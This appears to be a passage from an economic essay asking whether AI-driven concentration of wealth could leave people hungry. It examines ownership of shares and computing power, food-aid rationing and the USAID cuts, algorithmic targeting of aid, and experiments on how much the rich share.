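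The falls in share prices probably did little to reduce concentration. Suppose the top 1 per cent keep half of their wealth in shares and other Americans keep a fifth of theirs, which is consistent with the top 1 per cent owning about 54 per cent of all shares. If every share loses 12 per cent of its value, the top 1 per cent's portion of national wealth drops from 32.5 to about 31.7 per cent. They still own the same fraction of each company. If AI later replaces most work, who receives the income will depend on how much of each company people own, regardless of what the shares cost in December 2026.

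Wealth is even more concentrated in the world as a whole. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, by Lucas Chancel and colleagues, the richest 1 per cent of people own 37 per cent of global wealth, while the poorer half own 2 per cent. The richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, own about three times as much as the poorer half. Their share of global wealth rose from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to more than 6 per cent in 2025, though most of that period came before the AI boom.

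### Countries that own computers and countries that use them

Ownership of AI is more concentrated in a few countries than its use is. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI studied 500 large AI computing clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). About 75 per cent of the clusters' computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Companies owned 80 per cent of it in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, as governments and universities fell behind. The study covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. The national shares also measure where the clusters are, which may differ from who owns them. A data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company, which can send the profits home.

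Research is similarly concentrated. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40 per cent of the world's business spending on research and development. Some of the money from the boom goes to other countries. Roytburg reports that American net imports of the large computers used for AI had reached a rate of $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico make many of these machines or their parts, but the poorest countries make hardly any.

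Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates what share of working-age people use generative AI. In the second half of 2025, the share was 24.7 per cent in the richer "Global North" and 14.1 per cent in the "Global South". Use had grown by about 8 per cent in both over half a year, but the gap between them had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. The United States ranked 24th, at 28 per cent, behind the United Arab Emirates at 64 per cent. A country can therefore use AI heavily without owning much of what it runs on, but it then has to buy the service from abroad.

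The International Monetary Fund's *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a model to estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones, though the poorer countries also gain. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could end a long period in which poorer countries were catching up. Both are forecasts, and neither shows that AI has already made poor countries poorer.

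A fall in poor countries' export earnings would be more worrying for hunger, because Korinek and Stiglitz think automation abroad could push people below subsistence in this way. Call centres in the Philippines are a good place to look for such a fall, since they sell work that AI can increasingly do. The country's outsourcing industry reported $38 billion in revenue and 1.8 million workers in 2024, both up from the year before. AI could not yet handle many calls without help then, so later figures will be a better test.

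### A billion users and open models

More than a billion people now use AI, many of them for free. It has spread faster and more widely than most earlier technologies, which is evidence against the idea that only an elite will benefit. A farmer who learns from a free chatbot how to treat a diseased crop has more to eat, even though she owns no part of the company that made the chatbot. AI can improve her work or her harvest, but she could lose the benefit to her work if machines later made that work worthless, whereas a shareholder would still receive an income.

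Open-weight models also limit concentration. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so other people can download and run the models without paying the developer or asking permission. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

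A short gap between open and closed models limits what a closed company can charge. If it doubled its prices, many customers could switch to an open model about as good as the one they were paying for in the summer. Carvalho's scenario of an AI company threatening a country with a national strike also looks less likely, because the country could run its own copy of an open model.

A family or village would still need computers to run an open model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory. That requires about a dozen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, which together cost more than most families or villages could pay. People can rent such chips by the hour, but then part of the income goes to the data centre's owner. Open models may therefore move profits from the companies that train AI to those that own chips, power and buildings.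 The gap between open and closed models could also widen again if the few companies that publish strong models stopped doing so.

Open models do not protect wages, because cheap AI can still replace workers. But the money saved on wages would be spread among more business owners and customers than if one company controlled AI, so the elite would be larger and less powerful.

### How far the second and third steps have come

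The second step of the chain is that the gains from automation go to a few. This has begun to happen with wealth in the United States, because people who were already rich own most of the shares that AI has made more valuable. The evidence is much weaker for income. The labour share, which is the share of income paid to workers, was falling long before AI could do much work, and bookkeeping, oil prices and older automation can explain a large part of the decline. If AI is now speeding up the decline, the labour share should fall most in the industries that use AI most, and it should keep falling after oil prices settle. Economists could test both predictions within a few years.

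Leaving much of humanity without food would also require more extreme concentration than today's, because a country can have record inequality while nearly everyone earns enough to eat. Workers in American businesses still receive more than half of what those businesses produce, and an hour's work buys slightly more than it did a year ago.

The third step, in which an elite no longer needs to provide for others and no longer faces pressure to do so, can hardly be tested yet, because employers still need most workers and governments still depend on taxing their pay. If Congress voted next year to support young graduates who couldn't find work, that would be weak evidence that it would also support people who could never work again, since graduates vote, have parents who vote, and will probably pay taxes later. A refusal would also be weak evidence, because Congress might expect the graduates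 to find jobs soon. A better test would need a large group whose work had permanently lost its value while the rest of the country grew richer, and AI has not yet produced one.

Government revenue may give an earlier sign. Roytburg points out that the tax base could grow more slowly than the economy if more income goes to owners. For example, if a government taxes pay at 25 per cent and profits at 15 per cent, moving a tenth of national income from workers to owners costs it 1 per cent of national income. If profits are by then half of national income, it could make up the loss by raising the tax on profits by 2 percentage points. A rich country could easily raise that much, so if its government let revenue fall anyway, that would show how much influence the owners had.

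According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services than rely on payments to people without jobs. One of his reasons is that workers can demand better pay when employers compete for them. Creating these jobs might delay the third step for a long time. But a carer whose wages come from a tax on AI companies depends on that tax as much as someone living on a basic income does, although the carer has more leverage because people would soon notice a strike.

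## How food aid is rationed today

People in refugee camps and besieged towns already live on aid from donors who don't need their work. How donors treat them gives some idea of how an elite might treat people replaced by machines. In 2025 donors cut food aid sharply while AI's owners grew richer, so it is reasonable to ask whether AI wealth is already making people hungry.

### Hunger during the AI boom

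The UN's count of chronically hungry people has fallen since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that AI wealth is not causing starvation on a large scale. About 645 million people, or 7.8 per cent of humanity, were undernourished in 2025, according to WHO, 43 million fewer than in 2022. The share was 8.6 per cent in 2022 and 8.1 per cent in 2024, and 2025 was the third year in a row in which it fell.

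We still can't rule out that AI slowed the fall in hunger, because nobody can observe what 2025 would have been like without it. IPES-Food's *UN Hunger Report 2026* (2026), a response by a panel of food experts, notes that 61 million more people were hungry in 2025 than in 2019. But the two sets of figures together imply that the number of hungry people rose by about 104 million between 2019 and 2022, before AI companies earned much, and then fell.

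Africa has more hungry people than Asia, 309 million against 292 million. IPES-Food estimates that the number in Africa has risen by 81 per cent since 2010, and blames conflict, climate shocks, debt and dependence on imported food. The share of Africans who are hungry dipped from 20.3 to 20.0 per cent in 2025, but the continent's population is growing fast. The UN projects that 510 to 520 million people worldwide will be hungry in 2030, about a fifth fewer than now, but the projection leaves out extreme weather.

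Acute food insecurity has not improved in the same way. In 2025 it affected 266 million people in 47 countries and territories, or 22.9 per cent of the people assessed there, according to PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026). That share has roughly doubled in a decade. More than half of these people live in countries where war is the main cause of food insecurity. AI plays no visible part in it.

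The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, mentions AI among the economic risks for 2027. It warns that if investors decided AI would raise productivity less than they had hoped, growth could suffer and people could lose their livelihoods (WFP, 2026).

### How agencies grade hunger

Relief agencies grade acute hunger on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Analysts determine the phase from surveys of what families eat, measurements of children, and records of deaths. People in the first two phases don't count as acutely food insecure.

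| Phase | What it means for a family | People in 2025, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 3, crisis | It goes short of food, or sells things it needs in order to eat | 227 million |
| 4, emergency | It has large gaps in its food, and many children around it are dangerously thin | 38 million |
| 5, catastrophe | It has almost nothing to eat and has run out of ways to get more | 1.4 million |

Analysts classify famine by area rather than by family. Broadly, the classification requires that at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. In a town of 100,000 that means 20 deaths a day, so many people have died before anyone can declare a famine. Analysts confirmed famine in parts of both Gaza and Sudan in 2025.

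The grades depend on surveys, which aid cuts also reduce. In a paper for its board, WFP (2026) warned that widening gaps in the data could hide the true scale of hunger. A district that nobody surveys may drop out of the count even as its people get hungrier.

### From 266 million people to 80 million

WFP plans to help 91 million people in 2027, compared with 103 million in 2026, and needs $12.15 billion to do it, according to allAfrica (2026). Its earlier outlook for 2026 had proposed helping 110 million. The new target equals about a third of the 266 million people who were acutely hungry in 2025.

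WFP does not expect to meet even its target. It told its board that it would probably have only $7.6 billion, enough to reach about 80 million people. It said it had reduced its stated requirements because it expected less money and had trouble reaching people in some countries, not because fewer people were hungry. It cut the requirement for Sudan by 29 per cent, although needs there are growing rapidly. A falling appeal can therefore look like progress when it reflects lower expected donations. WFP acknowledges that "highly vulnerable people will be excluded".

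An aid agency with too little money can feed fewer people, give each person less, or stop sooner. The World Food Programme (WFP) plans to do some of each. With full funding it would spend $96 a year per person, but it expects to spend $77. At $96 per person, the money it expects to spend on 80 million people would cover only about 64 million.

When agencies cut rations, the number of people they help is a poor measure of how much help each person gets. In 2025 the group of agencies that coordinates emergency food and farming aid received 36 per cent of the money it had asked for and reached 77 per cent of the people it had targeted. On average, each person reached therefore received less than half of what the agencies had planned.

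Distance makes it harder to choose whom to feed. In parts of South Sudan, WFP can deliver food only by airdrop, which costs 70 times as much as delivering it by land, according to WFP (2025). The money spent delivering food to one isolated family could deliver it to 70 families near a road. An agency that wanted to save as many lives as possible might abandon the isolated family, even though that family may be the hungriest.

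The UN has also narrowed its appeals for all kinds of emergency aid. In June 2025 it issued a "hyper-prioritized" version of that year's appeal, for the 114 million people whose lives were most at risk. For 2026 it counted 239 million people in need. It aimed to help 135 million of them for $33 billion, with a core target of 87 million for $23 billion.

The core plan covers places where several needs, such as food, water and medical care, are severe at once, so it leaves out hungry people elsewhere. In Haiti, more than 60 per cent of the people in phase 4 live outside the chosen areas. WFP told its board that the food agencies' own cuts in 2025 had left out 43 million people, and that waiting could cost more because severely malnourished children need expensive treatment.

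This is triage, but in almost the reverse order of the Paddock brothers' plan, because WFP tries to help the worst-off first. It doesn't judge anybody hopeless, and with more money it could help the people it leaves out.

Food aid is rationed because it is short of money, though not by much. The World Food Programme expects to have $4.6 billion less than it says it needs for 2027. That gap is about 0.03 per cent of the wealth that the richest 0.1 per cent of Americans gained between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026. Closing it would still not feed people where fighters block convoys.

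### Four categories in a refugee camp

Refugees have been among the first to lose aid, because most have little land and few legal ways to earn money. More than a million refugees in Uganda lost food aid in 2025. In Niger, WFP cut its programme to 600,000 people and left 900,000 without help.

Kenya's refugee camps show how an agency rations food within one community. Until August 2025 everyone in the Kakuma camp received the same ration. WFP then sorted households into four categories by how vulnerable they seemed. Category 1, which included new arrivals and families headed by children, got 40 per cent of a minimum food basket. Category 2 got 20 per cent, and the other two got nothing. Across the Kenyan camps, 69 per cent of refugees still received food, according to WFP (2025). Families could appeal against their category.

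If a full basket supplies 2,100 kilocalories a day, a common standard for emergency rations, people in category 1 received about 840 and those in category 2 about 420. WFP described these rations as far below what people need to survive. Families had to find the rest by working, borrowing or selling what they owned.

Researchers who interviewed refugees in Kakuma argue in allAfrica's *Kenya* that sorting families by need did more harm than good. Nearly everyone in the camp is poor, and families with slightly more usually share with their neighbours. Giving a ration to a family that could manage without it therefore wastes little, while wrongly refusing one can be fatal. None of the refugees they interviewed supported the system, and one asked for everyone to get the same, "even if it's just a spoonful". The researchers met a single mother with no job and young children whom WFP had placed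 in category 3. Shops that relied on customers' aid money closed, and police killed at least two people during protests.

Equal shares would also have had a drawback. Suppose 29 per cent of people were in category 1, the share the magazine D+C reports for Kakuma's households, and 40 per cent were in category 2. Sharing the same food equally would have given everyone about 20 per cent of a basket. People in category 1 would have lost half their ration so that those in categories 3 and 4 could have something. Sorting makes sense if it reliably identifies the neediest people, but the researchers' main point is that it didn't in Kakuma.

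WFP later gave category 3 households a cash payment of $4. It has since reported modest improvements thanks to new funding, according to D+C, and hopes to raise rations further.

### The closure of USAID

Much of the lost money was American. The United States provided 43 per cent of government funding for the humanitarian system in 2023, mostly through the US Agency for International Development (USAID). On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered foreign aid suspended while officials reviewed it. Emergency food aid was exempt, and a later waiver covered other life-saving work, but many organisations could not get paid or had already received orders to stop work.

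Elon Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut spending. In early February, DOGE staff took over USAID's computer systems and locked employees out. Musk called the agency a criminal organisation, said Trump had agreed to shut it down, and boasted of spending the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". On 10 March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced the government was cancelling 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. In July the State Department took over what was left.

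People of different political views agree that DOGE was central to the closure of USAID. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Vought spars with Mark Pocan over claims children have died* describes DOGE as having essentially dismantled the agency. In *Schatz Condemns Trump's Illegal Dismantling Of USAID*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, the Democratic senator calls the closure illegal and points to internal memos that warned of huge numbers of deaths. In NOTUS's *Republicans reckon with the end of USAID*, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul criticises a "DOGE mentality" and objects that aid is not a business where "you just go to zero and then build it back up".

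Musk's formal authority is less clear. The White House told a court that he was only an adviser and could not make decisions himself. In March 2025 a federal judge found that he and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution by closing USAID, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. Trump and Rubio had the power to stop him but chose not to.

### Estimates of the deaths

Nobody has counted the deaths that followed the cuts. Researchers have estimated them in three main ways, and the results differ widely.

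*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest well-known figure, about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. About 4.5 million would be young children. The figure comes from a simulation in which USAID's funding was cut by 83 per cent in 2025 and ended from 2026. The simulation followed a comparison of death rates in 133 countries between 2001 and 2021 as the agency's spending there changed, adjusted for income, health care and other differences. Where USAID spent at least $7.10 per person a year, death rates were 15 per cent lower than where it spent less than $2, and 32 per cent lower among children under five.

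The comparison may overstate aid's effect because a government that is improving its clinics may also attract more American money, and statistical adjustments can't remove every such overlap. As a check, Cavalcanti and colleagues ran the same model on deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect. The forecast assumes that funding stops completely and that nobody replaces it, so it describes a worst case.

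The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank in Washington, used a simpler method:

$$\text{lives lost} = \text{lives saved per dollar} \times \text{dollars cut}$$

Researchers estimated that saving a life costs $3,457 through health aid and $17,837 through humanitarian and food aid. In the 2025 financial year, American spending on humanitarian and food aid was $1.9 billion lower than in 2024, which implies about 109,000 deaths. Spending on health aid was $3.1 billion lower, which implies about 900,000 deaths. The total is about one million, or about 510,000 if 2025 is compared with 2023 instead. Estimates based on new commitments, which affect later spending, range from 670,000 to 1.6 million deaths.

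These numbers are probably too high if officials protected the most effective programmes, as they did to some extent, and too low if the chaos of the closure did harm that doesn't appear in spending totals. The researchers write that without data from the ground such estimates "remain guesswork". Still, the forecast of 14 million deaths averages 2.3 million a year, well above their highest figure.

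A third approach models one disease at a time. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* estimates that a complete stop in American funding would cause 4.1 million extra AIDS deaths by 2030, with a range of 1.6 to 6.6 million. This method uses the known link between missed drugs and deaths, so it depends less on comparisons between countries. It also shows that many of the expected deaths come from disease, not hunger.

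Other rich countries cut their aid too. CNN's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* reports that cuts by all donors are projected to cause at least 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030. That is lower than the 14 million projected for the USAID cuts alone because the wider study assumed milder cuts in its main scenario, so the two estimates can't be added together.

### What officials deny

Rubio told Congress on 21 May 2025 that no one had died because of the cuts. He also said, "No children are dying on my watch," according to Devex's *Rubio*. The budget director, Russell Vought, has since disputed similar accusations in Congress. A State Department official quoted in Michigan Public's *Study* (2025) argued that the forecasts rest on false assumptions, because much life-saving work would continue and become more efficient. Asked about a later study in the medical journal The Lancet, a USAID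 spokesperson attacked the journal's record on the origin of COVID, according to Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* (2026).

The official is right that the worst forecasts assume more than the government has done. Rubio's claim that nobody died is much harder to believe. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Babagana, a seven-year-old boy in Nigeria with sickle cell disease, died after his mother took him to an American-funded clinic in February 2025 and found it shut because of the stop-work order. No one can prove that the clinic would have saved him. But the awards the government cancelled had supported HIV treatment for 2.3 million people, according to the Center for Global Development, and the cuts ended food aid for 2.4 million in Yemen. If losing that support had killed only one in a thousand of them, 4,700 people would have died.

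### What a few people could decide

A handful of people, including the richest man in the world, ended most of the programmes of the world's largest aid agency in seven weeks. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite a survey estimate that 79 million people whom aid groups had meant to help were no longer getting that help. The people who lost aid could not vote in the United States. This is the clearest recent case of concentrated wealth and influence affecting who gets food and medicine, and it happened in an established democracy.

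Total aid from donor governments fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, according to WFP. AI did not cause the cuts. Musk's fortune came mainly from cars and rockets, and Trump had tried to make deep cuts to foreign aid in his first term, but Congress refused. Britain, Germany and France also reduced their aid, with no comparable billionaire in charge.

The episode doesn't fit the intelligence curse neatly either. Americans didn't need the work of Yemeni or Sudanese families in 2024 or in 2025, so a change in their usefulness as workers can't explain why the aid stopped. Americans had paid for such people's food for decades, partly from sympathy and partly for strategic reasons, and the recipients had no way to make them continue. American aid took only 0.24 per cent of national income in 2023, so, as in the Irish famine, its low cost did not protect it.

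The Center for Global Development expected the US Congress to preserve most health and humanitarian funding for 2026. Nigeria's lawmakers added $200 million to the country's health budget, but American health aid to Nigeria may have fallen by about $500 million.

The rich could also replace the money. Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* that the current cuts by all donors could cause 7.9 million extra deaths in 59 poorer countries by 2030. In their model, a yearly 3 per cent tax on the wealth of the very rich, spent on aid, would avert 29.5 million deaths. The exact number is unreliable because it assumes that governments would collect the tax, give it away and spend a large, sudden increase in aid well. But even a much less successful tax could offset the cuts.

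### Algorithms that choose recipients

Poor countries often have no reliable records of who earns what, so finding the neediest people is slow and expensive. In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send cash to people who had lost income in the pandemic, but it had no up-to-date register of the poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes what the government did with help from the researchers and the charity GiveDirectly.

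They first used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest districts. Next they surveyed thousands of people by phone about their living standards and trained a program to link the answers to each person's phone use, such as how often and when they called. The program then estimated the poverty of millions of other subscribers, and the poorest in the chosen districts could receive payments on their phones.

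The researchers measured exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom a method wrongly leaves out. Their phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than choosing by place alone, but 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a full social register, which Togo didn't have. These percentages are relative, so if choosing by place missed 60 of every 100 of the poorest people, a method with 21 per cent fewer errors would still miss 47. In the rural programme, the phone method missed about half of the people it was meant to find, and it could never find those without a phone.

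That was a reasonable choice for a government in a hurry, because the realistic alternative was worse. The case for replacing surveys is weaker where there is time to do them. Phone habits also change, so a program trained on one year's data may misclassify people the next year.

Newer systems use more kinds of data. After hurricanes in the United States, GiveDirectly and Google used satellite images to find places that were both poor and badly damaged. WFP uses its SCOPE platform to register millions of people and check their identity with biometric data such as fingerprints, and it planned to expand AI tools for targeting in 2026. In Sudan, WFP used an online form and digital cash to get aid to 150,000 people under siege, whom it had not been able to help for two years. A person choosing recipients in an office could not have done that, so technology that can help exclude people can also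 help reach those whom others are trying to exclude.

The sharpest disputes have been over people wrongly denied aid. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials cancelled more than 1.8 million food ration cards between 2014 and 2019, many of them after a program merged government databases to look for people who didn't qualify. An Al Jazeera investigation in 2024 described a widow who lost subsidised food because the program wrongly matched her husband to a car owner with a similar name. When India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations, officials found that at least 7.5 per cent of the cases they reviewed were wrong. If that rate held for all 1.8 million cards, about 135,000 families lost food by mistake.

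*Automated Neglect* (2023), a Human Rights Watch report, makes a related complaint about a cash programme in Jordan that the World Bank helped to fund. The programme ranked families using 57 indicators, including whether they owned a car and how much electricity they used. A poor family might keep an old car to fetch water, or use a lot of power because its house is badly insulated, and either can make it rank as better off than it is. Relying on officials and village leaders is also imperfect, because they make mistakes and some favour their relatives. But an official who knows a family can notice things the indicators miss, such as a car that doesn't run.

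Shrinking budgets limit how much a more accurate program can help. Suppose 300 families in a district are starving and an agency can feed 300. If its program finds only half of the starving families, the other 150 get nothing. If the program becomes perfect but the budget falls by half, 150 starving families still get nothing. These programs predict who is poor. They don't set the budget, and they don't weigh one life against another, as language models have done in researchers' tests.

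The data that such systems collect can also give whoever holds it power over the people registered, who can hardly refuse to give their fingerprints if they need the registration card to eat. In 2019 WFP suspended part of its food aid in Yemen during a dispute with the Houthi authorities, who objected to its biometric registration. WFP wanted the system to stop officials from diverting food, while the Houthis said they feared losing control of the information. About 850,000 people in the capital lost rations for two months. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had passed data on Rohingya refugees, collected with the UN's refugee agency, to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The UN agency replied that refugees had agreed to the sharing, but many of those whom Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had asked them.

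## Experiments on sharing, AI advice and AI allocation

The rule for when an elite would pay for transfers assumed that it would spend 1 per cent of its income out of concern for others, but that figure was invented. Experiments in which rich people divide real money with strangers give some idea of how far off it might be. Other experiments test whether cheap AI help raises poor people's incomes, and whose lives language models favour when they have to choose.

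### Millionaires and law students

The most encouraging result comes from the Netherlands. In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited several hundred bank clients with at least €1 million each in their accounts. In one version, a millionaire received €100 and could give any part of it to a person on a low income, who had no say. The millionaires gave about €71 on average. In other studies of this setup, which economists call a dictator game, players have typically given less than a third of the money.

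In another version, the poorer person could reject the offer, in which case neither got any money. The millionaires offered slightly less, even though they now had a reason to worry about seeming mean. This is weak evidence against the view that elites share only under threat, because losing €100 is little threat to a millionaire.

American law students looked less generous. In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman and colleagues had 208 Yale Law School students play a dictator game in which giving up a dollar sometimes brought the other player only 10 cents and sometimes brought $10. They compared the students with 309 people aged 40 or under who broadly represented the American public.

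Varying the price separates selfishness from a dislike of waste. The researchers described each player with a function of the form

$$u = \left[\alpha\,x_s^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,x_o^{\,\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $x_s$ is what the player keeps and $x_o$ is what the other person receives. A completely selfish player has an $\alpha$ of 1, and one who cares equally about both has an $\alpha$ of one half. A positive $\rho$ means that the player cares more about the total (efficiency), and a negative one that she cares more about equality.

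Two equally unselfish players each have $10 to share with another person. One cares only about equality, the other only about the total. If each dollar given up brings the recipient 10 cents, the equality-minded player gives up $9.09, leaving player and recipient with 91 cents each, while the total-minded player keeps all $10. If each dollar brings the recipient $10, the equality-minded player gives up 91 cents, leaving each with $9.09, while the total-minded player gives up everything and the recipient gets $100.

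By this measure, 79.8 per cent of the law students cared more about efficiency than equality, compared with 49.8 per cent of the public, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. The students were also more selfish. Fisman told Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, that more than 30 per cent of them kept nearly everything in every round, about twice the public's rate. Yet Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the students by more than ten to one, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). Fisman and his colleagues suggested that these preferences could explain why American governments of both parties had done little about inequality.

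The finding that elites are more selfish may come from how the game was set up. *Are elites really less fair-minded?*, a critical replication, points out that the elite players took part in interactive versions while the public played the standard one. Someone who expects to receive money from another player may feel less need to give any away. When everyone played the standard version, the replication found no significant difference between the classes, and if anything, higher-class players were less selfish.

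### Dividing other people's pay

Later experiments avoid part of this problem by asking people to divide money they cannot keep. Two strangers do the same short task online, and one gets $6 while the other gets nothing. A third person, the "spectator", then decides whether to move some of the $6 to the one who got nothing. Since spectators gain nothing either way, their choices show what they think is fair rather than how greedy they are.

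Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019), in *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, recruited 465 spectators from the richest 5 per cent of Americans (household income above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets) and 417 from the rest of the population. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, compared 271 business students at Cornell University with the American public, using four earlier surveys for the public. The table converts both sets of results into the average amount the loser received out of $6.

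| Spectators | Loser's pay if a random draw chose the winner | Loser's pay if the better worker won |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 5 per cent (Cohn and colleagues) | $2.19 | $1.43 |
| Other Americans (Cohn and colleagues) | $2.56 | $1.58 |
| Business students (Preuss and colleagues) | $1.71 | $1.17 |
| American public, four surveys combined (Preuss and colleagues) | $2.13 | $1.29 |

In both studies the elite left the loser with less than the public did, but the difference is not large, and it is no bigger than the difference between one survey of the public and another. The rich people in the first row gave the unlucky worker slightly more than the public did in the last row. About 70 per cent of these rich people split the money equally when the winner had won only by luck, compared with 80 per cent of other Americans.

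A quarter of the richest 5 per cent moved no money to an unlucky loser, twice the proportion among everyone else. The published version of the study, *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (2023), finds that people who made their own fortunes accept inequality more readily, while people born rich have much the same idea of fairness as the general public. Many of the largest AI fortunes belong to founders. If the pattern holds for them, their heirs might share more willingly than they do.

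The business students differed most from the public when sharing was wasteful. When the loser got only 50 cents of every dollar the spectator took from the winner, the students allowed much more inequality, raising the Gini coefficient of the two workers' pay by 0.21. In the one comparable survey of the public, it rose by about 0.01, too little to distinguish from chance. A second group of Cornell students, business undergraduates, reacted to waste almost exactly as the first had. So although Fisman's finding about selfishness looks doubtful, his finding that elites care more about efficiency has independent support.

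That matters for food because an efficiency-minded donor may fund grain that reaches a port cheaply but refuse to fund airdrops in South Sudan.

### From six dollars to an economy

A game played for a few dollars may be weak evidence of how people who control an economy would act. The €71 that the Dutch millionaires gave away is about 0.14 per cent of what €1 million earns in a year at 5 per cent. If the economy were ten times as large as today's, feeding everyone would take 1.3 per cent of that income, so each millionaire would have to give €650 every year, about nine times as much as they gave once in the game. The researchers had also given them the €100, and people may part with a gift more easily than with money they think they have earned.

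Even small stakes change how people share money. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) ran an online dictator game with 1,195 people, some playing for real money and some for imaginary money. Those with imaginary money clustered around an equal split, while those with real money varied more. A smaller repeat with £5 showed the same pattern. A survey asking billionaires whether they would share would probably make them look more alike, and more fair-minded, than they are.

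Whether people share also depends on what other options they have. The economist John List showed in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) that far fewer players give anything when they can also take money from the other person. In the Dutch game, the worst a millionaire could do was keep the €100. The owners of an automated economy could also buy up farmland or lobby against taxes, so the standard game leaves out some of the most harmful things they could do.

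Millionaires who answer a researcher's invitation may also be more generous than those who ignore it. If one in ten replies and gives €71, and the other nine would each have given €20, the true average is about €25. Preuss and colleagues reduced this problem by running their experiment at the end of compulsory classes, though 67 of the 338 students quit before making a choice. But business students are not yet powerful, and most of the richest 5 per cent of Americans, a group of millions, own no noticeable part of an AI company.

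Rich people's reported giving to charity bears more directly on the question than any game does. Those in Cohn and colleagues' sample said they gave 6.5 per cent of their income, compared with 4.3 per cent for everyone else. If an AI elite gave at that rate, a fifth of its donations would cover the world's whole food bill in the tenfold economy. But people may exaggerate their giving in surveys, and only about a twentieth of American donations go to international causes, according to Giving USA's yearly count. If the elite sent the same share of its donations abroad, foreigners would receive about 0.3 per cent of its income, a quarter of what feeding everyone would cost.

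Being generous is also different from wanting the government to redistribute money. *Beyond Income* (Strehl-Pessina, Bergolo and Leites, 2025) combined tax records with surveys and paid online games in Uruguay. The top 1 per cent of earners supported redistribution much less than others did, but differences in altruism explained little of this gap. Political ideology, views of government and beliefs about whether people earn their success explained much more. In *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, Rodemeier and Sun found that Americans of all political views showed strong concern for the poor when they made choices with real money. They still voted for less redistribution than those choices implied, because they disliked having the government do it.

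This gap between giving and voting could be serious for hungry people. A rich person can care about the poor and still oppose the tax that would feed them every year. Under the altruism argument, a few generous owners would be enough, but their gifts would have to replace a public programme that other owners, and perhaps the givers too, had voted down.

The rich also don't always decide policy. Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Whose preferences matter for redistribution*, compared 93 countries and found that the wishes of poorer citizens were a better predictor of how much governments redistributed than the wishes of middle-income or richer citizens. This doesn't prove that poor people's wishes caused the policy, because people may come to want whatever their country already has. Preuss and colleagues cite research on the United States in which policy followed the wishes of business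 groups and the richest tenth, and similar studies of Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. The experiments on elite preferences are therefore most relevant to countries where policy already follows an elite's wishes.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

An elite might share its AI more readily than its income, since adding a user costs so little. The best test of what that would do for poorer people is a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). A randomly chosen group got an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest got an ordinary business guide. Owners with the adviser could ask it anything, such as how to attract customers or what to charge.

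On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial did just over 15 per cent better with it, and those that had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. If one shop had been making $10 a day and another $5, they would then make about $11.50 and $4.60, so the first would earn two and a half times as much as the second instead of twice as much. For a family that already spends most of its income on food, losing 40 cents a day can mean a smaller meal.

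The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out. Such advice helps people who can tell which ideas suit their business. For example, a trader with healthy margins can afford a price cut that brings in more customers, while one who barely covers her costs may lose money on every extra sale.

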